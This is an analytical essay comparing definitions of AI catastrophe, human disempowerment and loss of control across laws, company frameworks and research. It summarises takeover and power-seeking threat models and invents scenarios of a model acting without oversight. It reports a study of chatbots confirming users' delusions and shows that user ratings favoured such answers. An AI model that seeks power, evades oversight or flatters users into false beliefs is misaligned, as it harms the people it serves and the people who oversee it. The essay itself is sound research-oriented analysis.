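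OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company complies with the law. Its definition of systemic risk includes contributing to more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. It says that the company's older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. When OpenAI (2026) published the new framework, it called the older one the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

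Carnap would not have objected to two definitions for two purposes, but readers need to know which one a statement uses. If OpenAI announced that a model posed no significant risk of severe harm, the model might still be able to help someone kill 500 people.

### Thresholds for researchers and forecasters

People who study threats to the whole world need a much higher bar. In the introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković wrote that a disaster that caused 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would count as a global catastrophe, while one that caused 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in losses would not. They deliberately left the cases in between vague because they saw no need for a precise cut-off at that stage. The book was meant to bring together research on asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers, and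 no bet or fine depended on the definition.

Forecasters can't leave that gap, because they may have to score a prediction about an event that falls into it. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. It defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The participants included experts on particular risks and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests.

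The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. Superforecasters gave 2.13% and 0.38%. In both groups, the forecast was at least four times lower under the stricter definition, extinction.

The 10% threshold is exact and simple, but not very similar to ordinary usage. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, so it would not count as a catastrophe. The five-year limit excludes another clear case. If AI systems caused 900 million deaths at a steady rate over thirty years, about 150 million people would die in each five-year period, which is less than 2% of the population. This may not matter much for the tournament, whose organisers wanted to compare beliefs about sudden, enormous disasters. But a low forecast probability of catastrophe is not evidence that a world war is unlikely.

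An exact definition isn't always usable. In a later project on disagreements about AI, the Forecasting Research Institute counted an "unrecoverable collapse" as an existential catastrophe. One way to qualify was for the human population to stay below a million for at least a million years. This condition is precise and captures permanence rather well, but no judge will ever be able to confirm that it has been met. Forecasters can still use it to compare their beliefs, as long as nobody expects to score their forecasts.

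### Catastrophe as a lost future

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. He thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the surviving 1% could rebuild civilisation, which might then last for a very long time.

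A definition based on the number of deaths can't capture this, because both wars pass any threshold up to 99%. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) has a definition that can. It defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Under both definitions, an outcome that everyone survives can be an existential catastrophe if it permanently rules out nearly everything worth having.

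The concept has been fruitful in ethics because general conclusions follow from it once we add some assumptions about value. Bostrom estimated that at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future if it can support a billion people at a time for another billion years. If each of those lives matters as much as one today, then reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is worth a hundred million lives in expectation, even though nobody could measure such a small change. A threshold of "more than 50 people" doesn't support a comparable argument.

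This fruitfulness comes with a great loss of exactness. To say that humanity has lost its potential, we need to know which futures were possible, how good they would have been, and whether the loss is permanent. People disagree about all three, and observation can't settle the first two. But we can't simply replace potential with something easier to count, such as survivors or years of economic decline, because the ethical argument depends on the value of what is lost.

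"Potential" is also ambiguous. It might mean the best future that humanity could still reach, or it might take into account how likely people are to reach it. Ord left this question open. In a 2015 paper on existential risk and hope, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord had proposed a definition based on probability. An existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of most expected value. Reading "most" as more than half, this means

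expected value after the event < ½ × expected value before it

Suppose humanity has a 60% chance of a future worth 100 and a 40% chance of one worth 0, so the expected value is 60. Then a tyrant takes control of the world. The regime has a 5% chance of ever falling, which would restore the old prospects. Otherwise the future is worth 0. The expected value is now 0.05 × 60 = 3, which is a loss of 95%, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe. But the future worth 100 is still possible. If potential means the best future people can still reach, humanity hasn't lost any potential.

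Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition classifies this case more sensibly. Its form is exact, but like Peano's axioms, it needs an interpretation before anyone can apply it. Someone who thinks the regime has a 60% chance of falling would calculate an expected value of 36 and conclude that the takeover was not an existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks the regime is less likely to fall could conclude that it was, even if they agree about everything that has happened so far.

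### One disaster or many small harms

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who works on AI, distinguishes two ways AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. A *decisive* risk involves an abrupt and overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An *accumulative* risk involves many smaller harms that make each other worse. For example, manipulation could destroy trust in public institutions while insecure software, surveillance and economic disruption weaken them further. Eventually society is so fragile that an event it could once have survived makes it collapse permanently.

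The two kinds of risk differ in how they lead to catastrophe, but both can end in the same outcome. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions depend only on the outcome, so they can cover either kind. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition can fail to cover an accumulative catastrophe if we apply it to one event at a time. If four events each remove 20% of the remaining expected value, about 41% is left (0.8⁴). Humanity has then lost most of its prospects, though no single event meets the definition. Treating the whole sequence as one event avoids this problem, but then we need a rule for which events belong together.

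California's definition can cover only a large incident during a slow collapse. If the last step was a cyberattack that cut off electricity to a continent, the law might cover the attack, but not the years of damage that made it fatal. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament could count the collapse if enough people died within five years. The EU's code mentions risks that compound or cascade. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework could also cover some slow harm, because the company tracks a capability most closely only if the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", and a gradual harm can be irremediable. But the risk must also be measurable and severe, and a decline in trust would be hard to measure and might kill nobody.

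Kasirzadeh's distinction shows that someone who looks only for sudden disasters could observe an accumulative one for years without recognizing it. The distinction doesn't establish how likely either route to catastrophe is.

### Rating the definitions

The ratings below are for a member of the public who hears that an AI system could cause a catastrophe and wants to know how worried to be. California's definition was meant to trigger a duty to publish information, and it would rate higher for that purpose.

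| Definition | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity | Inference that breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, and New York since 2026: catastrophic risk | medium, as it excludes fatal errors and slow harm | high for the amount of harm, low for its probability | high for legal duties, low elsewhere | low | "There is no catastrophic risk, so the model won't kill many people." |
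| EU: systemic risk | fairly high, though it can include lesser harms | low | medium, as it directs attention to many kinds of harm | medium | "It is a systemic risk, so many people could die." |
| OpenAI: severe harm | high for sudden disasters | medium, as "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" are approximate | fairly high for setting priorities | high | "The harm would not be severe, so it would be acceptable." |
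| Bostrom and Ćirković: global catastrophe | high for worldwide disasters | low between 10,000 and 10 million deaths | fairly high for comparing different dangers | high | "It is not a global catastrophe, so one country could cope with it." |
| Forecasting Research Institute's tournament: 10% of people within five years | low, as it excludes the Second World War | high | high for comparing forecasts | high | "A catastrophe is unlikely, so a world war is unlikely." |
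| Bostrom, and Ord: lost potential | low for "catastrophe" alone, as most disasters don't qualify | low | high for ethics | high in wording | "It is an existential catastrophe, so people will die." |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord: most expected value lost | low, for the same reason | high in form, low until someone supplies values and probabilities | high for ethics and decisions under uncertainty | medium | "It is an existential catastrophe, so recovery is impossible." |

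### Five invented events

Testing the definitions on the same cases makes the differences clearer. Imagine that each of these events happens:

1. *Cyberattack.* A frontier model, acting without human oversight, destroys data and equipment worth $1.2 billion. Nobody is hurt.
2. *Ten attacks.* Over a year, one group carries out ten chemical attacks with expert-level help from a frontier model. Each kills 40 people and injures nobody else.
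3. *Wrong doses.* A model that sets drug doses makes an error and kills 5,000 patients in a week.
4. *Pandemic.* Terrorists use a frontier model to create a virus that kills 900 million people in three years. Civilisation is very likely to recover, and does.
5. *Lost control.* Over twenty years, governments everywhere hand their decisions to AI systems, until elections no longer change anything and nobody knows how to reverse this. Nobody dies as a result.

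Several of the definitions are about risks, so the table shows whether the harm that occurred is of the size and kind they describe. We assume that the harm was foreseeable and that the developer could have prevented it.

| Definition | Cyberattack | Ten attacks | Wrong doses | Pandemic | Lost control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California as enacted, and New York since 2026 | yes | no | no | yes | no |
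| California's bill in July 2025 | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| New York's original act | yes | yes | unclear | yes | no |
| EU: systemic risk | probably | probably | unclear | yes | probably |
| OpenAI: severe harm | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Bostrom and Ćirković: global catastrophe | no | no | no | yes | unclear |
| Forecasting Research Institute's tournament | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Bostrom, and Ord: lost potential | no | no | no | no | depends on what the systems do |
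| Cotton-Barratt and Ord: lost expected value | no | no | no | no | depends on values and probabilities |

It is unclear whether the wrong doses would count under New York's original act, because a court would have to decide whether a person who made the same error would have been reckless or grossly negligent. It is also unclear whether they would count under the EU's definition, because an older or simpler model might have made the same error, and then the risk wouldn't be specific to the most advanced models. The error would certainly count as a serious incident in the EU.

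The pandemic is a catastrophe under every definition that counts deaths, but it isn't an existential one, which is a catastrophe from which humanity can't recover. That definition doesn't measure how terrible an event is for the people who live through it, so it doesn't imply that only existential catastrophes matter.

Two people who use Ord's definition could disagree about whether losing political control to AI systems is a catastrophe, because they value different things. If the systems govern well and leave people free to pursue nearly everything they care about, one person may conclude that humanity has kept most of its potential. Another, who thinks people's ability to govern themselves is a large part of what makes a future good, may conclude that most of the value is gone even though everyone is comfortable. More facts about the systems might not settle the disagreement.

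### What "single incident" gives up

The ten attacks kill 400 people, almost eight times the number that California's law requires, but they don't count as a catastrophe because the deaths must occur in a single incident and none of the attacks is large enough. If the same group had killed 51 people in one attack, the harm would have qualified.

In practice the law covers more than this suggests, because its definition is about risk. After two or three attacks, a developer could hardly deny that an attack with more than 50 victims was foreseeable, so its published safety framework would have to address that risk. The gap is more serious for reporting. In each attack, the people using the model remain in control of it and haven't stolen it. Unless the authorities treat the deaths as harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, the developer apparently has no duty to report any of the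 ten attacks.

The cyberattack is also a less clear case than the "yes" in the table suggests. Suppose the model breaks into 1,200 companies over six weeks and does $1 million of damage to each. The total of $1.2 billion exceeds the law's $1 billion threshold, but only if the break-ins count as one incident. Someone therefore has to decide which damage to add up before applying the threshold.

There are still good reasons for the single-incident clause. If copies of a popular model, acting without oversight, stole $10,000 from each of 200,000 people over a year, the total would be $2 billion, but most people would call this a crime wave rather than a catastrophe. If separate harms could be added together without limit, almost every widely used model would eventually pass the threshold, and the term would no longer identify unusual dangers. A single incident also gives investigators a date,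 a place and a chain of causes to examine.

California's July wording was a reasonable compromise. Its phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" would have counted ten attacks by one group as a single event, though lawyers might have argued about whether it did the same for the 200,000 thefts. A definition could instead add up all the deaths from similar uses of one model within twelve months and set a higher threshold for the total, say 200. That would cover the ten attacks even if ten unconnected people had carried them out, but it would lead to more disputes about which uses are similar.

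Neither change would make the loss of political control count as a catastrophe, because there are no deaths or damaged property to add up, however long the period. A definition can cover this kind of harm only if it includes another criterion, such as whether people can still overrule the systems that govern them.

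## What do people mean by human disempowerment?

Someone who warns that AI will disempower people hasn't yet told us which people, what they will lose power over, or who will have that power instead. Carnap's advice was to clear up such matters before judging any definition. Five questions separate most of what writers on AI mean by the word:

- *Who loses power?* It could be one person, a group such as a country's voters, or humanity as a whole.
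- *What do they lose power over?* They might lose their grip on their own beliefs and choices, the means to live a decent life, or their influence on where civilisation is heading.
- *Who gains it?* AI systems might, or the people who own them. If the world simply becomes too complex to steer, nobody does.
- *How does it happen?* Someone may seize power, people may hand it over bit by bit, or a machine may talk them out of using it.
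- *Can they get it back?*

A general could use AI-controlled drones to seize a country, and a man could let a chatbot write every message he sends. Both would be cases of disempowerment through AI, but we could learn almost nothing about one from evidence about the other.

### Losing power to AI systems that seek it

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) set out an argument with six premises, the last three of which concern disempowerment. The fourth is that some AI systems that can plan will seek power in ways nobody intended, causing perhaps more than a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth is that this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, and the sixth is that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

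Carlsmith quantified the damage but not the disempowerment, and warned readers that imprecise concepts in the argument might mislead them. An analogy with chimpanzees helps clarify the term. Chimpanzees are disempowered relative to humans even though no single person or institution rules the world. Humanity could likewise be disempowered by many competing AI systems without any one of them taking over. The analogy is less helpful for deciding what counts as *losing* power, since chimpanzees never ran the world.

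Carlsmith was right to make catastrophe a separate premise. He doesn't assume that humans should always keep power, and worries about disempowerment imposed on people by systems they have lost control of. A reader can therefore accept that humanity will be disempowered and still deny that this would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability that all six premises will hold by 2070 at about 5% in 2021 and above 10% a year later. The probability of disempowerment alone must be at least as high, because it doesn't depend on the sixth premise, that the disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

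In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung (2024) argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and gives human extinction as an example. Extinction would leave humans with no power, but counting it as disempowerment makes the prediction less specific, as in the 2023 survey question that combined the two outcomes.

### Power over people and power to do things

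Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, does for "power" roughly what Carnap did for "probability". *Power-over* is the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. *Power-to* is the ability to do a wide range of things. Bales uses the distinction to find the mistake in a simple argument:

1. Whenever one party gains power, another loses it.
2. AI systems will gain power.
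3. So others, probably including humans, will lose it.

The first premise is plausible for power-over. But the usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal, and having such resources is power-to. A researcher who gets rich by curing cancer can do more than before, and so can her patients. The two premises use "power" in different senses, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

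Better arguments have to specify which kind of disempowerment they predict. Bales describes three:

- *Domination* is illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach who decides how the team trains doesn't dominate the players if they consent and the coach is working for their benefit.
- *Incapacitation* is the loss of people's ability to build a good life, including food, shelter, friendships and meaningful activities.
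- *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

One of these can happen without the others. If AI systems controlled every army but let people live as they pleased, nobody would be incapacitated, but humanity would probably have lost its say over civilisation. The systems would also dominate people if unused power counts as domination, as the philosopher Philip Pettit thinks it does. A human dictator who ruled the world would not disenfranchise humanity in Bales's sense, since a human would still be making the decisions, though everyone else might see little difference between that and rule by AI.

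The kinds of disempowerment also depend on different assumptions. AI systems would have a reason to actively dominate people only if human labour were useful to them or human resistance threatened them. Very weak systems couldn't do it, and very strong ones might have no reason to. Their abilities would have to fall in a "Goldilocks zone" in between, which may not exist. Force would also have to work better than trade. Incapacitation doesn't require any of this. A system with a sufficiently ambitious goal could use up the resources people live on even if it had no interest in them. Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment rests on strong assumptions, and that the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative.

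In one of Bales's cases, people keep most of the Earth's resources and flourish there, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humanity has almost no say in the larger civilisation, so it is largely disenfranchised. Bales leaves somewhat open whether it is also disempowered, because the answer seems to depend partly on how bad the situation is. Carnap would have asked what the word is for. A government planning for the next fifty years could safely leave this case out of its definition, but a philosopher who cares about humanity's long-term potential has good reason to include it.

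### Losing power gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose power without anyone seizing it. In their view, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought to function. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies and governments will come under pressure to use it, and these systems will no longer need people. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens' taxes, and can take less notice of what citizens want. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position.

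For Kulveit and colleagues, people are disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They distinguish a relative and an absolute form:

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People may be prosperous, but direct a shrinking share of resources | People struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy |
| Culture | Human culture flourishes but becomes marginal | People no longer understand or benefit from the culture around them |
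| States | Elections continue but matter less | The state disregards or suppresses its citizens, under laws they can't understand |

Suppose people direct $70 of the spending in a $100 economy. The economy then grows to $10,000, and people direct $210 of it. They can buy three times as much as before, but their share has fallen from 70% to about 2%. In Bales's terms, their power-to has grown while they have moved closer to disenfranchisement. A forecast of "disempowerment" could describe either these people or people who can't afford food, unless it specifies whether the loss is relative or absolute.

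Kulveit and colleagues also propose indicators to track. The economic ones include AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. Cultural indicators include how much popular content is made by humans and how common close relationships with AI are. Political indicators include the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it.

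Such figures would show where AI is doing more, but not always that people have less influence. Tax law was complicated long before AI, and an AI system might make it simpler. Kulveit and colleagues say it is an open question how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. They also don't know at what point the loss of influence becomes critical.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that handing decisions to AI could be a very good thing. An aligned AI, meaning one that reliably pursues what people want, might make better decisions than flawed humans and so increase their effective control. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats every delegated decision as lost power. Someone who hires a good lawyer usually gets more of what she wants, though it also matters whether she can dismiss the lawyer. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each system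 with its designers' intentions isn't enough, because competition can still push the economy or the state away from what people need.

### Losing the way back

Dismissal is central to the definition that Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October. For them, humanity is permanently disempowered if it has permanently lost both of the following:

- meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, and
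- any realistic means of restoring that influence.

Disempowered people may still be numerous and prosperous. To have meaningful influence, people must be able in practice to challenge decisions and change what the machines are for, but they don't need to supervise every machine. Depending on AI, temporarily delegating decisions and temporarily losing control don't count as permanent disempowerment.

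This helps with the case of the government whose ministers have accepted all of an AI system's advice for ten years, partly because nobody on their staff can check it. If the ministers could train new staff and start rejecting advice, they have lost influence but can regain it. It is less clear what to conclude about people who could reclaim their decisions only by doing themselves ruinous harm, because Sienicki and Sienicki don't specify how much harm a restoration can involve and still be "realistic".

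They write human influence at time *t* as a number between 0 and 1, H(*t*), but stress that this is shorthand and not a calibrated scale. The number doesn't show how influence is distributed, so a world in which ten people decide everything might score as high as a democracy. A low score also can't establish that disempowerment is permanent, because H could fall to 0.05 for fifty years, which would be terrible, and then recover.

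Because the definition requires the loss to be permanent, it is suitable for discussing existential risk but poorly suited to early warning. People living through the fifty years couldn't tell whether the loss was permanent, and by the time anyone was sure, it would be too late to act. A definition for early warning would have to drop "permanent" and use signs that the loss is becoming harder to reverse, such as the disappearance of staff who can do the work without AI.

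### Disempowerment in conversations

All these accounts concern humanity or whole societies, and most of them describe futures nobody has observed. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied something much smaller that they could look for in real data. They call someone *situationally disempowered* if at least one of three things is true, and the term applies by degrees:

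1. The person has a false picture of the world.
2. The person makes value judgements that are not authentically their own.
3. The person acts in ways that don't fit their values.

Suppose someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is scrubland, or pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she doesn't really rank them that way. Or she might be short of time and send in a chatbot-drafted comment that misstates her view.

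Under Sharma and colleagues' definition, losing a skill isn't disempowerment by itself, as when someone relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. Neither is changing one's behaviour, deferring to someone else's judgement, or living in circumstances one dislikes, such as wanting close friendships and not finding any. The definition even allows a prisoner to be fully empowered within his situation if he sees it accurately and acts on his own values, though most people would consider a prisoner a clear case of disempowerment. But it gives Sharma and colleagues a concept they can look for in the text of a conversation.

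Even so, a transcript rarely reveals someone's authentic values, so they mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A doctor has the potential to disempower a patient because she controls his prescriptions and much of what he knows about his illness, but a good doctor doesn't do so. They counted disempowerment as actual only if the conversation contained signs of it, such as regret or action on a false belief.

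The data were 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each kind of potential in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Potential for | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs of actual disempowerment |
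|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | between 0.01% and 0.076% | none found |
| Distorted actions | The user leaves many decisions in different areas of life to the AI | between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them.

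Rates this low are sensitive to mistakes. If the model wrongly rated only 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe for distorted beliefs, false alarms would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". But Sharma and colleagues think the figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it. They caution against treating any of the rates as precise.

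### From single conversations to humanity

If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean about 76,000 daily conversations with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. That would be a serious problem for many people, but it differs in kind from the disempowerment of humanity.

Situational and gradual disempowerment can each occur without the other. Everyone in a society could see the world accurately and act on their own values, yet have no influence because machines did all the work and governments no longer needed citizens. It is also possible for millions of people to send messages they regret while elections and courts work as well as ever. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much of the situational kind.

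They do suggest a link. People working with AI may produce work that no longer reflects their own values but does well because it is faster or cheaper. If such work crowds out the rest, the economy and culture could drift away from what people care about. Drawing that conclusion from the conversations would require evidence that the distortions affect important work as well as private life, that they last, and that they push many people in the same direction. A study of separate conversations can't provide much of this evidence.

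Low rates of severe cases give little reassurance about humanity as a whole either. Suppose 5 million voters consult the same assistant, and a slight slant in its answers shifts 2% of their votes to one party. Those 100,000 votes could decide a close election, although a rater might find nothing worse than "mild" in any of the conversations.

Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Developers who trained a model only on such ratings could push every copy of it toward disempowering answers. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which is used in training to predict which answers people will prefer. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, choosing the answers it ranked highest didn't make disempowering ones much more or less common.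 The preference model was therefore a better training signal than user ratings alone, but it didn't solve the problem.

### Loss of control as a rival term

Laws and company policies refer more often to "loss of control" than to disempowerment. Loss of control usually describes what has happened to an AI system, while disempowerment describes what has happened to people, and either can occur without the other. A rogue program could run undetected on a few servers for years without harming anyone, and a company could use a system it fully controlled to deprive millions of people of any say.

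In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition. Some authors require an AI more intelligent than humans and others only a sufficiently capable one. The International AI Safety Report's definition implies that there is no clear way to regain control, while the EU's code of practice doesn't require this. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees, based on severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm):

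- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience, but less economic damage than the threshold for a national-level event in the US government's Strategic National Risk Assessment.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

The borrowed threshold lets officials compare AI with other dangers they already prepare for. Stix and colleagues say none of the boundaries are meant to be exact. To place twelve scenarios from the literature on a graph, they used economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence. This makes it hard to represent a failure that is very expensive but over within a week.

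The study leaves out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. Economic damage would also be a poor measure of it, since the economy could boom while people lose their influence over it. A finding of no risk of strict loss of control would not mean that people would stay in charge, though an official might read it that way.

### Control as getting what one sets out to get

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, bring the term back to people. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A town that wants clean drinking water, for example, has to meet four requirements:

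- It can choose this goal, and change it later.
- It has a working control loop, which means that it tests the water, decides what to do and does it.
- It has enough different responses for whatever may go wrong, from a burst pipe to a drought. Chin and colleagues call this requisite variety.
- Its waterworks and contractors have goals that fit well enough with its own.

The town can lose control without anyone else gaining it. If a faulty AI scheduling system stops chemical deliveries, the water is no longer safe, but the AI hasn't taken over anything. Whether control is lost also depends on whose control is meant and at what level. The waterworks may lose control of one pumping station while the town still gets clean water.

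By this definition, people have lost control many times without AI. For example, a government that aimed to keep inflation below 3% and saw it reach 20% had lost control of prices. Chin and colleagues conclude that loss of control is possible with AI far below superintelligence, and that the potential for it has existed for a long time.

The definition loses some similarity but gains fruitfulness. It stays close to everyday speech, in which people say that a government has lost control of prices, but moves away from the specialised use in AI safety, where "loss of control" usually means that an AI system has escaped human control. In return, it gives researchers evidence to work with. There are no past takeovers by superintelligent machines to study, but researchers can study how control loops failed in banks, hospitals and governments, and ask whether AI makes the same failures more likely.

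I expect the resulting generalisations to be rather uninformative, though, because they have to cover water supplies, inflation and AI takeovers alike. Zoologists made "fish" more fruitful by narrowing it, whereas this definition widens "loss of control". Under this definition, a warning that AI will make people lose control rules out very little, since one failed delivery could make it true. Specifying who loses control, and at what level, restores most of the warning's content. For example, "Humanity will lose the ability to choose its own long-term goals" is a strong claim under anyone's definition.

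Another difficulty is that people who have given up hoping for anything the machines won't give them may set modest goals and achieve them all. Requiring that success is not guaranteed excludes some of these cases, but not people who must work hard for the little they still want. These people could count as being in control, although most of us would call them disempowered.

### Which account covers what

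The table shows which explicanda each account covers. "Out of scope" means that an account mentions or allows for a case but isn't intended to cover it.

| Account | One person's beliefs, values or actions go wrong | People can't build a decent life | A few humans take power from everyone else | AI systems seize power from humanity | Humanity loses influence gradually | Must the loss be permanent? |
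|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | no | only as part of humanity's loss | no | yes | only if power-seeking AI causes it | yes |
| Bales | no | yes, as incapacitation | out of scope | yes | out of scope | no |
| Kulveit and colleagues | only as part of a wider change in culture | yes, as absolute disempowerment | out of scope | out of scope | yes | only for an existential catastrophe |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | no | not by itself | unclear | yes | yes | yes |
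| Sharma and colleagues | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Stix and colleagues, on loss of control | no | only through damage from an AI out of control | no | only if it causes enough damage | out of scope | only for the strict degree |
| Chin and colleagues, on loss of control | yes, if it stops the person achieving their goals | yes, if they still aim for one | yes, for everyone else | yes | yes | no |

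## Can disempowerment be given a mathematical definition?

Sienicki and Sienicki's number for human influence was only shorthand, and they gave no way to calculate it. Other researchers have defined power as a quantity that can be calculated, at least in small models, and disempowerment is then a fall in that quantity. Such a model lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one situation to another.

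A small example helps to compare the measures. Each evening a woman can go to her home, a friend's house, a clinic or an empty car park. Then a machine closes two of the four.

### Empowerment

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed measuring an agent's influence by how much information its actions can carry to its later situation. They called this *empowerment*. Imagine that the woman wants to send a message to someone who sees only where she ends up. Her empowerment is the most information she could send in this way. In the notation of Salge, Glackin and Polani's *Empowerment* (2013), it is

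empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the agent's action, S is what its sensors register afterwards, and I(A; S) is the number of bits of information that either one provides about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. Engineers call the same quantity channel capacity and use it to measure how much data a noisy telephone line can carry.

With four places open to her, the woman can make two yes-or-no choices, so she has 2 bits. With two open she has 1 bit, and if she would end up in the same place whatever she did, she has none. In general, full control over N distinguishable situations gives log₂ N bits (*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, 2026).

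She has 1 bit left whichever two places the machine closes. Losing her home and her friend's house counts the same as losing the clinic and the car park, because the definition doesn't mention goals.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives a more extreme case. A robot can arrange a person's surroundings in one of two ways for three steps. In the first, she has seven switches that affect nothing she cares about, and she can't attain any of her four possible goals. She can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives her 8 possibilities per step and 9 bits of empowerment in total. In the second arrangement, the switches don't work, but she can attain whichever goal she likes. Only 13 courses of events are then possible (each goal at the first, second or third step, or none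 at all), which is 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would therefore choose the first arrangement.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved the converse, that someone who can reliably attain many different goals must have at least a certain amount of empowerment. They also measured how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happened. A high score on this measure doesn't mean the person attained the goal, because a machine that always delivered the wrong one of two outcomes would reveal the goal just as well as one that always delivered the right one. In 1,000 randomly generated environments, this measure and empowerment ranked the same one of 50 situations highest only 58% of the time.

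Empowerment also depends on which parts of the future count, which *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) represents as a choice of sensor. If somebody divides the car park into fifty numbered spaces and the sensor registers which one the woman is in, her empowerment rises from 2 bits to 5.7, though her life is the same. It also depends on whether the calculation uses the real effects of her actions or the effects she believes they have, which *Active Inference* (2026) calls objective and subjective empowerment. If a chatbot convinces her that the clinic has closed, only her subjective empowerment falls.

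There is some evidence that the measure corresponds to something people feel. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites studies in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration, and did better when their empowerment was high. But a measure that scores seven useless switches higher than four attainable goals is not very similar to the ordinary concept of power. The measure is exact and simple, and has been fruitful mainly for motivating artificial agents that have no other goal.

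### Averaging over possible goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, brought goals into the definition. They wanted to know whether AI systems would tend to seek power, but their measure can also describe a person's position. One takes many possible goals, works out how well an agent that acted perfectly would do at each, and averages the results:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

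- s is the agent's present situation.
- R is a reward function, which gives every situation a number and so represents a goal. The average is over many such functions.
- V is the total reward that the agent can expect if it acts as well as possible.
- γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

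Suppose each of the woman's four places gets a random reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and she can go to the best one and stay there. She can expect a reward of 1/2 with one place open, 2/3 with two (the average of the higher of two random numbers), and 4/5 with four. Closing two of the four places therefore lowers her POWER from 4/5 to 2/3, and again it doesn't matter which two.

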